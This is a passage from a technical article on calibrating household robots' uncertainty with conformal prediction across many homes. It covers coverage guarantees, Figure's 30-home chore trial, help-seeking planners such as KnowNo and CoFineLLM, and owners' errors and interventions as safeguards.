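- 1 ÷ ((K + 1) × N(k)) for each task in home k
- 1 ÷ (K + 1) for the new home, whose unknown score counts as infinite.

The threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − ε.

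Suppose a developer has collected 20 tasks from each of nine homes and 220 from their own flat. For an 85% target, the ordinary threshold is the 341st lowest of the 400 scores, with 59 above it. If the robot does well in the developer's flat, all 59 could come from the other nine homes, where they would make up a third of the 180 tasks. If the ten homes and the new one are weighted equally, each home has a weight of 1/11, and each task in the nine homes has a weight of 1/220. The target allows 15% of the total weight above the threshold, and the new home's 1/11 counts towards that. At most 13 tasks from the nine homes, or 7%, can then be above the threshold.

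The weighted threshold is strict because there are few homes. With K homes, coverage for a task in a new home is at least 1 − ε and, if there are no ties between homes, at most 1 − ε + 2/(K+1). With ten homes and an 85% target, the upper limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict how cautious the robot can be. With 100 homes and the same target, coverage is between 85% and 87%.

Lee and colleagues also prove that CDF pooling is the same method with a slightly higher error level. The guarantee for CDF pooling is 1 − ε − (1−ε)/(K+1), which is about 77% for ten homes at an 85% target. When every home supplies the same number of tasks, CDF pooling is nearly identical to ignoring the homes and calibrating on all the tasks together. A developer who does that with ten homes can still promise about 77% on average, though not 85%.

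Dunn and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with an 80% coverage target, running 500 trials of each setting. One of their methods, double conformal, calibrates first within each group and then across groups.

| Method | Coverage and width, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Coverage and width, 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
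| CDF pooling | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
| One case per group | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |
| Double conformal | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |

With 50 groups, all the methods except double conformal give similar results. The choice among them matters mainly to a developer with few homes. No weighting can provide information about kinds of home that are missing from the sample.

### Using the first few tasks in the new home

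The methods described so far make predictions for the first task in a home where no data has been collected. After a week of use, the robot might have ten tasks for which the owner has confirmed the right answer. Ten tasks are too few to set a useful threshold from this home alone, but ignoring them would waste information.

Adding them to the calibration data as one more home breaks the symmetry. The calibration homes have however many tasks the developer collected there, while the new home has ten because ten is how many the robot has finished. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, restore the symmetry by borrowing a size from another home:

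1. Choose at random a calibration home with more than ten tasks, and call it the donor.
2. Treat the new home as if it will eventually have as many tasks as the donor, and remove the donor from the calibration set.
3. In every remaining home, including the new one, use the first five tasks to adapt the score to that home.
4. Calibrate on the other tasks, with equal weight per home, and count the new home's unseen tasks as infinite.

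The paper adapts the score by blending a general prediction with the average outcome of the group's first few cases. A robot could instead put the owner's first five answers into the language model's prompt. If the owner sent Monday's leftovers to the compost bin, the model might assign more confidence to the compost bin on Tuesday. The developer would have to prompt the model the same way for every calibration home to keep the scores comparable.

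Most of the benefit comes from the adapted score. Suppose there are 30 calibration homes with 40 tasks each. Without the ten new tasks, the weight at infinity is 1/31, or 3.2%. With them, the new home has a share of 1/30, and 30/35 of that share belongs to unseen tasks, so the weight at infinity is 2.9%. If the donor had only 12 tasks, the weight would be about 1%. A variant of the method restricts which homes can be donors for efficiency.

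Mallick and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − ε if homes are exchangeable, tasks within a home are independent draws, and the number of tasks in a home is unrelated to what the home is like. Robot data could easily violate the last condition. If owners with awkward kitchens send the robot back after half a dozen tasks, calibration homes with few tasks will be harder than those with many, and selecting homes with more than ten tasks will favour the easy ones. The guarantee is also still an average over homes. The method makes better use of what the robot has learned about a particular household, but it does not guarantee coverage for that household.

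### How many homes a guarantee needs

To get a guarantee that covers whole homes, a developer can score each home by its worst task, as Dixit and colleagues did with rooms. If the scores are based on 40 tasks per home, a new home counts as covered when the prediction sets contain the right answer in all of its next 40 tasks.

The most cautious threshold is the highest score among the K homes. For this threshold to cover less than a share c of all homes, every calibration home must have come from the easiest share c, and the probability of that is c multiplied by itself K times. Setting this probability to 1% gives the coverage that the developer can promise with 99% confidence:

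0.01^(1/K).

| Calibration homes | Share of new homes covered, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 0.63 |
| 30 | at least 0.86 |
| 44 | at least 0.90 |
| 90 | at least 0.95 |
| 459 | at least 0.99 |

These numbers hold only if the homes are drawn independently from the population of homes, and they don't depend on how many tasks the developer records in each. Doubling the tasks per home extends the guarantee to more tasks in each covered home, but it doesn't raise the share of homes covered.

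If the worst home sets the threshold, one unusual kitchen can make the robot ask constantly in every home. Using a lower score as the threshold requires data from more homes. To guarantee a rate of 85% with 99% confidence, a developer needs 29 homes to use the highest score, 42 to use the second highest and 53 to use the third highest. Data from hundreds of homes would therefore let the developer reduce the robot's questions as well as guarantee a higher rate.

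### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure tested robots running its Helix 2.5 model in about as many homes as an 85% guarantee requires. Its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do chores there without any new training (Adcock, 2026).

Figure reported these results for its own robot. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of Figure's write-up, describes the procedure. Figure trained one version of the model for each of three chores, using other locations. It then used those versions unchanged in the 30 homes, where it collected no data. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and any safety intervention counted as a failure.

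| Chore | Successes in 140 trials | Without pretraining on human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Make a bed | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, gives the success rates but no calibrated error rate. A customer can learn from a success rate of 56% how often the robot finished these chores in these homes, but not which attempts would fail. A prediction set with more than one option would at least mark the doubtful ones.

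The trial is still one of the better tests of robots in unfamiliar homes, and the gap between the two versions of the model is far too large to be chance. But the 56% is less precise than it would be if all 420 trials were independent, which would give a margin of about five percentage points either way. There were about 14 trials per home, so if the correlation between trials in the same home was 0.2, the margin is about nine points.

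If Figure had scored each home by its worst trial, 30 homes would have been enough for an 86% guarantee, but with this robot the guarantee would have been uninformative. At these success rates, and assuming independent trials, only about one home in 4,000 would have no failures in 14 attempts, so nearly every home's score would have recorded a failure. Worst-case calibration requires either a much more reliable robot or a score for a narrower question, such as whether the robot identified the right object.

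Robot makers disagreed about the result on similar grounds. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes Figure's claim that the robot succeeded at least once in all 30 homes. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the rival firm Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that a system that generalises would work in a new place every time. Some success in every home is still informative, because an average success rate of 56% could also come from 17 homes where everything worked and 13 where nothing did.

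### The average home and this home

An 85% guarantee over homes can hide the same split. Suppose one home in seven has a glossy black worktop, and the robot's detector fails on everything on it. In the other six, the prediction sets always contain the right answer. Coverage over all homes is 6/7, or 86%, so the guarantee holds. But a household with a black worktop has 0% coverage every day, and the owner can't tell this from the guarantee.

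If the developer recorded only one task per home, they could not tell this case from one in which every home has 86% coverage, because about one score in seven would be above the threshold in both. Recording several tasks per home would reveal the difference, because in this case the misses would all be in the same homes.

An owner would prefer a guarantee that holds for their own home, whatever it contains. Lee and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and co-workers (2005), Lei and Wasserman (2014), and Barber and co-workers (2021) that no method can give one without further assumptions. The proofs apply when situations are described by continuous features, so that no situation recurs exactly. If a method that predicts a number guarantees coverage in every such situation, for every possible distribution, its prediction intervals must be infinitely wide.

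Comparing two imaginary worlds shows why. In the first, people in kitchens like this one want their leftovers in the fridge. The second is the same, except that in a tiny share of those kitchens, including this one, people want them in the compost bin. If the share is small enough, the calibration homes will almost certainly include none of these exceptions, so the developer will have the same data in both worlds and the method will produce the same prediction set. For the guarantee to hold for this kitchen in both worlds, that set must include both the fridge and the compost bin.

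The same reasoning applies to any other answer. For a planner such as KnowNo, with five options and an 85% target, each option would have to be in the set at least 85% of the time. The sets would then contain at least 4.25 options on average, so the robot would ask about nearly everything.

The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every home under every distribution, but weaker guarantees can still limit total failure. For data with repeated measurements, Lee and colleagues offer a guarantee they call second-moment coverage, which limits the average squared miss rate to ε². Squaring makes misses concentrated in a few homes count for more than the same number spread evenly across homes.

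Their version concerns several answers to the same situation, but a developer could apply the idea to several tasks in the same home:

1. Pick two tasks at random from each calibration home and keep the lower of their two scores.
2. Calibrate on these lower scores with an error level of 0.15², or 2.25%.

The lower score exceeds the threshold only when the robot misses both tasks, so the chance of missing two random tasks in a new home is at most 2.25%. A robot that misses every task in a home is certain to miss both, so at most 2.25% of homes can be total failures, compared with 15% under the ordinary guarantee. This limit holds on average over calibration sets, and a finite threshold requires at least 44 homes. The method also makes the prediction sets larger. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of repeated measurements, the increase was very small when the model was accurate and larger when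 it fitted badly.

### What naming groups of homes can add

A developer who suspects that black worktops cause errors can put homes with them in a separate group with its own threshold, so that the robot asks their owners many questions instead of making mistakes without warning.

Each group needs enough homes of its own. An 85% guarantee with 99% confidence takes 29 homes per group, or 174 for six groups. To be 99% sure that all six guarantees hold at once, the developer needs 40 homes per group. Combinations of traits require many more homes. Five yes-or-no traits, such as pets, children and black worktops, divide homes into 32 groups, which would take 928 homes at 29 each.

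The developer needs less data if the groups overlap. They compute one threshold for homes with pets, another for homes without, and so on for each trait. The robot uses the highest threshold that applies to its home. Each home then counts towards five groups, one for each trait, and 58 homes could be enough if every trait splits them evenly. Coverage holds for homes with pets and for homes with black worktops, but not necessarily for homes with both.

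Grouping homes by trait doesn't help with a trait that nobody has identified. If one home in fifty has a trait, a developer with 30 homes has about a 55% chance of never seeing it, and so may never think to make it a group. The robot also has to know which group a home belongs to before it starts work. The guarantee within each group is still an average, so the robot could fail completely in one in seven homes with a black worktop.

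### How homes get into a calibration set

This arithmetic assumes that the calibration homes are a random sample of the homes where customers will use the robot, but in practice developers use the homes they can get access to.

Figure used rentals, though the reporter for 极客公园 thought the homes in the videos still looked a lot like 30 well-lit show flats. The robot worked with the sofas and beds already there, but Figure chose the toys, towels and bedding in advance to make sure the robot had not trained on them, and people scattered them before each trial. This is a sensible way to test generalisation, but a calibration set made this way would contain no household's own clutter or personal items such as an insulin pen.

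A large landlord could supply many more homes. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the company has a partnership for pretraining data with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units worldwide. If Figure also drew its calibration homes from Brookfield, it could easily reach 459. The resulting 99% guarantee would apply only to Brookfield's units, which exclude owner-occupied homes. Adding more homes from one source makes the estimate for that source more precise, but no more representative of customers' homes.

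People who volunteer their kitchens to a robot company probably like gadgets and have room for a robot, and many will tidy up beforehand. Homes in one city share building styles, shops and recycling rules. Scanned buildings, such as the ones Ren and colleagues used for *Explore until Confident*, are easy to visit thousands of times, but they don't include people cooking dinner or leaving drawers open.

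One way to check a source of calibration homes is to imagine mixing one customer's home in with them and asking someone to pick it out. If the homes are exchangeable, nobody could do better than guessing. If the customer's home is the only one with post on the counter and a child's drawings on the fridge, the homes aren't exchangeable, though how much this changes coverage depends on whether such things affect the scores.

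A developer could come closer by drawing names at random from its order book and asking those customers to take part. The order book represents the right population, since the promise concerns people who buy the robot, not households in general. Some customers will refuse, perhaps because their homes are chaotic. If 30% refuse and the robot covers 85% of tasks in the homes that accept, coverage over all customers could be as low as 0.7 × 85%, or about 60%, if the robot fails at every task in the homes that refuse. This is unlikely, but the developer can't rule it out without data from some of those homes. Even a perfect sample of this year's customers may not match next year's, because early buyers of a new machine differ from those who wait.

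### A test on held-out homes

For any particular robot, a developer could measure how well the promise carries over to new homes, and the test needs no new statistics.

1. Draw homes at random from the order book, and record how many customers refuse.
2. Freeze the model, and check that it has not trained on data from any of these homes.
3. Divide the homes at random into a calibration group and a test group, keeping all of a home's tasks together.
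4. Compute the threshold from the calibration homes, and fix it before anyone visits a test home.
5. In each test home, let the household choose the tasks, say 20 of them, and have a person record the right answer every time, including when the robot is sure of itself.
6. Report the coverage in each home as well as the average.

Reporting each home separately would expose a case like the black worktops, because some homes would have 20 misses out of 20. If one home in seven were like that, a test group of 30 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The developer would need 149 test homes to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one home in fifty.

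With 100 test homes, the measured share of homes in which the robot covers every task is accurate to about seven percentage points if the true share is near 85%. The random division rules out a difference in population between the two groups of homes, so a result well below target would mean either that the calibration method is at fault, for example because it treated tasks from one home as independent, or that the sample was unlucky.

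A developer could then repeat the test on the same test homes, using a threshold set from rented homes or scans. If coverage stays on target, these cheaper substitutes are adequate for this robot and these customers. If coverage drops, the developer could use the size of the drop to choose a stricter threshold.

Splitting the scanned buildings from *Explore until Confident* would be a cheaper trial run. With 107 test buildings and roughly two questions each, measured coverage would be accurate to within five to seven percentage points, depending on how similar each building's questions are. The trial would show whether a threshold set on some scanned buildings works on others, but setting one for customers' homes would still require visiting some of them.

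## Whether asking for help makes up for lost coverage

A developer who can't get a representative sample of customers' homes may still hope that the robot's questions will make up for the lost coverage. If the threshold is wrong for a particular house, the robot should often be unsure there and ask the owner, who can correct it. People who think no guarantee covers unforeseen objects disagree, because a strange house can make the model confidently wrong, and then the robot won't ask for help.

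### What a question can repair

Suppose the owner can see the scene, picks the right option if the robot offers it, and rejects the list if it doesn't. The outcome then depends on the prediction set:

| Prediction set | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right option | the robot acts | success |
| Several options, including the right one | the robot asks and the owner picks | success |
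| Several options, all wrong | the robot asks and the owner stops it | task unfinished |
| One wrong option | the robot acts | failure without warning |

A question rescues a task only if the right option is already in the set, so questions can't raise the success rate above coverage.

A robot that accepts free-form answers can also recover when the right option is missing from its set. If it offers the red mug and the blue mug, the owner can reply "neither, the glass one". *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) describes software that works out what a user wants. When the set is too long to make a sensible question, the system asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a human operator. But if the set holds only one option and that option is wrong, the robot doesn't ask, so accepting other kinds of answers doesn't help.

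### The same number of questions in a harder house

A shift can lower the success rate without changing how often the robot asks. The figures below are invented, and each column describes 100 tasks.

| Prediction set | Homes like those in calibration | An unfamiliar house |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right option | 45 | 30 |
| Several options, including the right one | 42 | 35 |
| Several options, all wrong | 3 | 10 |
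| One wrong option | 10 | 25 |
| **Coverage** | **87%** | **65%** |
| **Help rate** | **45%** | **45%** |

The robot asks its owner 45 questions in either house, but it makes 25 mistakes without asking for help in the unfamiliar house, compared with 10 in the familiar homes. If questions didn't count against the robot, its success rate would rise to 90% in the familiar homes and 75% in the unfamiliar house, which is still a 15-point gap. If the new house made the model even more confident in its mistakes, the robot would fail more often because it would ask for help less.

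The owner rejects the whole list in 3 of 45 questions (7%) in the familiar homes and in 10 of 45 (22%) in the unfamiliar house. A robot could keep count of these rejections as a useful warning, though they give no direct information about the tasks on which it didn't ask.

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist a person through a series of steps, calculates a score by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. If each request for help counts as one question, the score in the example falls from 0.87/1.45 = 0.60 to 0.65/1.45 = 0.45. Only someone who knows which actions were right can see this drop, so the score is useful in a developer's trials but not to an owner at home.

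### Fewer needless questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) argued that success and help rates also don't show whether the robot asks good questions. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the task counts as a success even though an apple isn't a soda. They therefore added six measures, including the exact set rate, overasking and overstepping. The exact set rate is the share of tasks on which the prediction set holds all the acceptable options and nothing else. Overasking is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway. Overstepping is the share of actions the robot takes without asking on which it is wrong or overconfident.

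Their planner has a library of 400 example tasks. For each one, a language model is given the correct options and generates an explanation of why they are correct. For a new instruction, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples, generates similar reasoning about the new task, and then scores the options. Calibration works as in KnowNo. The researchers tested the planner with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written kitchen tasks, many of them involving hazards such as plastic trays and hot ovens. The conformal versions had an 85% target.

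| Method | Success | Help rate | Overasking | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, no calibration | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

Introspective planning removed most of the needless questions, but its conformal version was no better than KnowNo at asking when it should. KnowNo acted alone on 22.5% of tasks and overstepped on 35.3% of those, while the conformal introspective planner acted alone on 37% and overstepped on 21.6% of those. Both overstepped on about 8% of all tasks. The uncalibrated version did much better but has no guarantee. Part of its lead comes from the conformal planners' 85% target, which lets them drop the right option fairly often.

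None of those tasks involved a shift, but Liang and colleagues also ran KnowNo on 100 tasks with objects and instructions that were new to it. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 83% on familiar tasks to 80% on the new ones, and the help rate rose from 74.5% to 86%. With GPT-4, success rose from 83% to 85%, and the help rate fell from 72% to 61%. With only 100 tasks, either change in success could be due to chance. But the help rates moved about 11 points in opposite directions while success hardly changed, so a change in the help rate is a poor guide to coverage. For their own planner, they report results on the new objects only for the uncalibrated version, which with GPT-4 succeeded on 92% of tasks and asked for help on 65%.

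### Training a model to ask less

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of questions by changing the language model itself. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the right action a high probability. CoFineLLM adds a penalty for wrong actions that would end up in the prediction set:

penalty = max(confidence in the strongest wrong action − cutoff, 0), if the right action is in the set, and 0 otherwise.

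If the cutoff is 0.20 and the model scores the right action 0.60 and a wrong one 0.35, the penalty is 0.15, the amount by which the wrong action's score exceeds the cutoff. If the right action scored 0.15, it would be outside the set and there would be no penalty, so the model learns to get the answer right before it learns to exclude wrong actions. The cutoff depends on the model, so the researchers recompute it periodically during training from 400 calibration missions.

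The researchers trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to steer an agent through a simulated grid of keys, balls, boxes and doors, with a 95% target. Before training, the agent had to ask for help at every step. They then tested the trained model on a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without changing the cutoff. The figures below come from 400 missions in the familiar setting and 80 in the new one.

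| Training | Setting | Coverage | Help rate (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | familiar | 98.7% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary | shifted | 95.1% | 11.7% |
| CoFineLLM | familiar | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| CoFineLLM | shifted | 98.1% | 6.0% |

The ordinary model's results look like a mild version of the invented example. Its failures rose from 1.3% to 4.9% of missions, while its help rate fell by one percentage point. Someone who tracked only how often the robot asked for help would have concluded that the new setting suited it slightly better. With 80 missions, the rise is about three extra failures, so it could be partly luck.

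CoFineLLM kept its coverage and asked for help less often even when the objects changed, which is encouraging. But the shifted grid had 15 cells, compared with 36 in the original, so the missions were probably shorter and easier. The simulator also gave the model a correct description of every object and its position. Wang and colleagues ran some of the plans on a wheeled robot with an arm in a miniature street, which shows that the plans can run on hardware, but they did not measure coverage separately there.

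### Quiet and wrong in the kitchen

AmbiK, the benchmark of paired clear and vague kitchen tasks, has the most extreme case of a quiet robot. In 42% of the pairs, the vague task turns on the owner's preferences, so the robot should always ask. Besides KnowNo, Ivanova and colleagues tested two related conformal methods, all with an 80% target:

- LAP, by Mullen and Manocha, multiplies KnowNo's score for each option by two checks. One is whether the objects it mentions are in the scene, and the other is how likely the model thinks it is that the action is possible and safe.
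- LofreeCP, by Su and co-workers, needs no probabilities from the model and relies on repeated answers instead.

KnowNo and LAP never asked for help on any kind of task when they used GPT-4. KnowNo's sets contained 9% of the keywords from the intended actions on clear tasks and 2% on preference tasks, and LAP's contained 8% and 2%. LofreeCP, using the small open model Llama-2-7B, asked for help on at least 99% of tasks of each kind, but its sets contained only about half of the keywords, so its owner would often have to choose from a list that lacked the right option.

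The calibration and test tasks both came from AmbiK, so nothing shifted between them. Under those conditions, conformal coverage of 2% at an 80% target is close to impossible, so either the strict keyword score explains most of the gap or the calibration went wrong. The help rates also conflict with another result. Ivanova and colleagues report that with GPT-4, KnowNo's set was larger for the vague task in 16% of pairs, which can't happen under their definitions if no set ever held two options. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how far coverage can fall.

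### Acting, asking or learning a skill

A robot can also understand a request but lack the skill to carry it out, in which case no answer from the owner will help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that tries to distinguish a missing skill from an unclear request. Its control policy proposes ten movements. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras would see next, simulates each movement, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. Another model then scores each description against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above".

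If the calibrated prediction set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and later learns from the correction. This turns some failures of skill, which KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover, into requests for help. The set must also include every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo's needs to include only one, so a robot told to put a cup in "a bin" should ask which bin.

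The researchers tested two physical tasks, in which an arm put a cup into one of two bins or inserted a table leg into one of two holes. They calibrated on 80 instructions with an 85% coverage target and ran 40 trials of each task. Coverage met the target with their preferred score, but the trials included no distribution shift to test it. In the cup task, the test instructions came from the calibration list. A person controlled the arm for 6% of steps in the cup task and 5% in the table-leg task, counting each answered question as one step. Separate rates for questions appear only in charts.

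After the cup robot had learned from corrections, its success rate on vague instructions rose from 65% to 80%. But the number of trials in which it failed without asking for help also rose, from two to four out of 20 on vague instructions and from one to two on clear ones. These counts are small, and Yuan and colleagues had recalibrated after the retraining. Still, as with introspective planning, the robot asked for help less often but did not make fewer of these mistakes.

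Of the calibrated planners, only KnowNo and CoFineLLM were tested on new objects, and both were given correct written descriptions of the scene. Neither test shows how coverage or how often the robot asks for help would change if it had to interpret an unfamiliar kitchen through its camera.

### Scores for models that hide their probabilities

KnowNo needs the probability of each option letter, which companies that sell access to frontier models often don't provide. Yuan and colleagues used the newer Gemini 3 for the descriptions but scored their options with the older Gemini 2.0, because they wanted token probabilities for a comparison and its interface supplied them.

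A developer can get a score by asking a model the same question many times. Suppose the model answers a request about a bowl 20 times, and names the plastic bowl 13 times, the metal one six times and a mug once. The shares 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05 can stand in for confidences, with one minus the share as the nonconformity score. With KnowNo's cutoff of 0.21, both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks for help. The rank argument works for any score, so the guarantee is the same as long as the developer keeps the model and sampling method the same between calibration and use. If the company updates the model, the old threshold has no guarantee.

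Sampling takes 20 queries per decision and gives a coarse score. When the model strongly favors a wrong answer, all 20 samples may name the metal bowl, so the plastic bowl, which is correct, scores zero, the same as an absurd option. If the right answer is missing from the samples in more than 15% of calibration cases, an 85% target forces the cutoff down to zero. The prediction set then includes every possible answer, even those the model never produced. LofreeCP separates tied options by adding two finer measures to the frequency, one of how scattered the answers are and one of how similar they are in meaning.

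The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence in words. Yuan and colleagues found that these self-reported numbers worked better than token probabilities, which often favoured particular options and left out other valid ones. They improved the numbers further by having the model list what the person might mean before it scores any action:

confidence in an option = Σ (probability of a meaning) × (probability that the option is right, given that meaning).

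Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. When prompted to choose directly, the model tends to pick that hole with high confidence. If it first estimates a 0.7 probability that the person is right-handed and 0.3 that they are left-handed (invented numbers), the right-hand hole gets 0.7 and "none of the above" gets 0.3. Both are above a cutoff of 0.25, so the robot asks for help.

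Self-reported confidence can also be uninformative. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), six open vision-language models diagnosed a simulated robot's failures from camera images, and their stated confidence did not predict whether the diagnosis was right. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The order of the options also affected their answers more than the evidence did. In three of the combinations of model and failure type, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when it was last in the list, but at most 6% of the time when it was first. KnowNo shuffles its options; otherwise, "an option not listed here" could be just as sensitive to its position.

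*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and Stanford, describes a planner of the newer kind. OpenAI's GPT Astra controlled a humanoid robot in a kitchen that the system had never seen. The robot first explored the room and built a digital copy of it. GPT Astra then chose among ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. When asked for "my medicine", which was out of sight, the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer and handed the medicine over.

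The project page describes retries and visual feedback for correcting failed movements, but no calibrated rule for when to ask a person. Those checks would catch a missed grasp, but might not catch the robot picking up the wrong medicine from a drawer that held two people's tablets. To add a conformal rule, a developer could repeatedly sample GPT Astra's choice of skill and target on several hundred requests with known answers, then use the results to set a threshold for asking. The requests would have to come from many kitchens for the threshold to be useful in a new one.

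### When the owner answers wrongly

None of these conformal planners accounts for a person giving wrong answers. In KnowNo's proof, the person always picks the right option if the prediction set contains it, and Liang and colleagues count a task as a success whenever the set contains what the user wanted.

Allowing for mistakes is simple if their rate is known. Let e be the probability that the owner picks wrongly when the right option is on the list. Then

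success rate = coverage − e × (share of tasks on which the robot asks and the list contains the right option).

In the familiar homes of the invented example, that share is 42%. An owner who errs one time in 20 causes about two more failures per 100 tasks, so success falls from 87% to 85%. An owner who errs one time in five causes about eight more, so success falls to 79%. Since the share can't exceed one, the success rate is at least 1 − ε − e for new tasks like those in calibration. A developer who wants to promise 85% success and expects 5% of answers to be wrong can calibrate for 90%.

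This remedy makes the robot ask more questions, and its owner may answer less carefully as a result. A robot that asked about everything would succeed only as often as its owner answered correctly. The developer could avoid estimating e by having real owners answer during calibration and counting whole tasks, as Liu and colleagues do with their simulated expert. But owners might answer more carefully in a short trial than they would after six months.

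The options a robot offers affect how much harm a careless answer can do. On tasks chosen for their hazards, Liang and colleagues found that 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets with GPT-4 included an unsafe option. The success rate was still 83%, because it assumed a perfect user who never picks an unsafe option. A tired user might pick one, such as microwaving a metal bowl, and the robot would then have permission to do it.

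Pathak and Krishna do model human error, though their rule for asking isn't conformal. Their simulated person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

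- acting: 11 − 10p
- asking: 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask if p, the probability that its choice is right, is below about 0.59. When p is 0.4, the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. When p is 0.8, it is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. If a question carried a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. If a wrong repair added 50 instead of 10, the robot should ask whenever p was below about 0.87. Unlike KnowNo's rule, this one can therefore set a different threshold for a hot stove than for a can of soda.

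However, the rule needs an accurate value of p, and an unfamiliar house can make the measured value wrong, just as it can make a threshold wrong. The models also did not follow the rule when given the penalties, and they asked about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as large. Asking did help, and the four models with enough data reached 70% to 81% accuracy when they asked, roughly matching the simulated person's 80% reliability. That person knew the true cause of each failure and gave the same reply however the robot worded its question, so 80% is a generous assumption for someone called in from another room.

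### Questions about the wrong object, and empty houses

An honest and attentive owner can still give a harmful answer if the robot's question misidentifies the object. Suppose a robot mistakes loose dishwasher tablets for mints and calls out, "Do the mints go in the sweet jar or the snack drawer?" The owner, in the next room, says the sweet jar. Both options are wrong, but nothing in the question gives the owner a reason to stop the robot.

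This is the steel-jar problem again, and asking a question makes it worse in one respect because the owner has now approved the action. Showing a photograph with each question would help, as would asking the owner to confirm what the object is. Yuan and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It assumes that the predicted outcomes match what will happen and that the descriptions of them are correct and complete. Yuan and colleagues leave errors in both to future work.

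If nobody is at home, the robot can't complete the tasks it needs to ask about. In the invented example it asks on 45 tasks in 100, so an owner who is out for half of those 45 would come back to about 22 unfinished jobs. Waiting is harmless with a basket of laundry but could do damage with a pan on the stove. If the robot stops waiting and picks its highest-scoring option, the guarantee no longer applies. Messaging the owner's phone or a remote operator would keep the robot working, but a remote person sees the kitchen only through the robot's camera and can't check anything outside its view.

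### A person who can stop the robot

Someone in the room can also step in without being asked. This is the best answer to wrong single options, because a person's judgement doesn't depend on the calibration set. An owner who sees the robot carrying a metal bowl to the microwave can shout "stop", however unusual the house is. In the example's unfamiliar house, an owner who caught 15 of the 25 silent mistakes would leave ten, the same number as in the familiar homes. Stopping the robot prevents damage but doesn't finish the job, so success stays at 65% unless the owner also says what to do instead.

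The owner has to be watching, though. Yuan and colleagues compared their robot with a method in which a person watches every attempt and takes over whenever they see fit. In the cup task, the person controlled the arm for 10% of steps but had to watch the other 90%. An owner who does that saves little time compared with doing the job themselves. A robot that rarely asks for help may also lead its owner to think it rarely needs watching.

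Some problems are also hard to see. Pathak and Krishna trained classifiers to work out whether a simulated gripper had dropped an object because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. The best classifier using camera images was right 55% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing, while one using the robot's force sensors was right 99% of the time. This gap is partly built in, because the simulator doesn't draw any of the three causes, and the researchers didn't test human observers. An owner can also stop the robot without knowing why a bowl is slipping. The result matters more for the advice the owner gives next, since "try again" is the wrong advice if the bowl is too heavy. Mistakes that cause no visible trouble, such as placing medicine neatly in the wrong drawer, are easier to miss altogether.

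A robot could make the owner's job easier by announcing each action and pausing for a few seconds before anything hard to undo. Hearing "I'm putting the metal bowl in the microwave" lets someone nearby object even when the prediction set holds only one option, and it takes less effort than answering a question. Announcements wouldn't help with the dishwasher tablets, because a robot that mistook them for mints would say it was putting away the mints.

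Before counting the owner as a safeguard, a developer would need to know how often owners catch the robot's mistakes. The developer could stage harmless errors in trial homes, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard, and record how many the owners stop. With 100 staged errors, the measured rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if the errors came from only a few homes. The trial should run for months, because people probably watch a new robot more closely in its first week than they do later.
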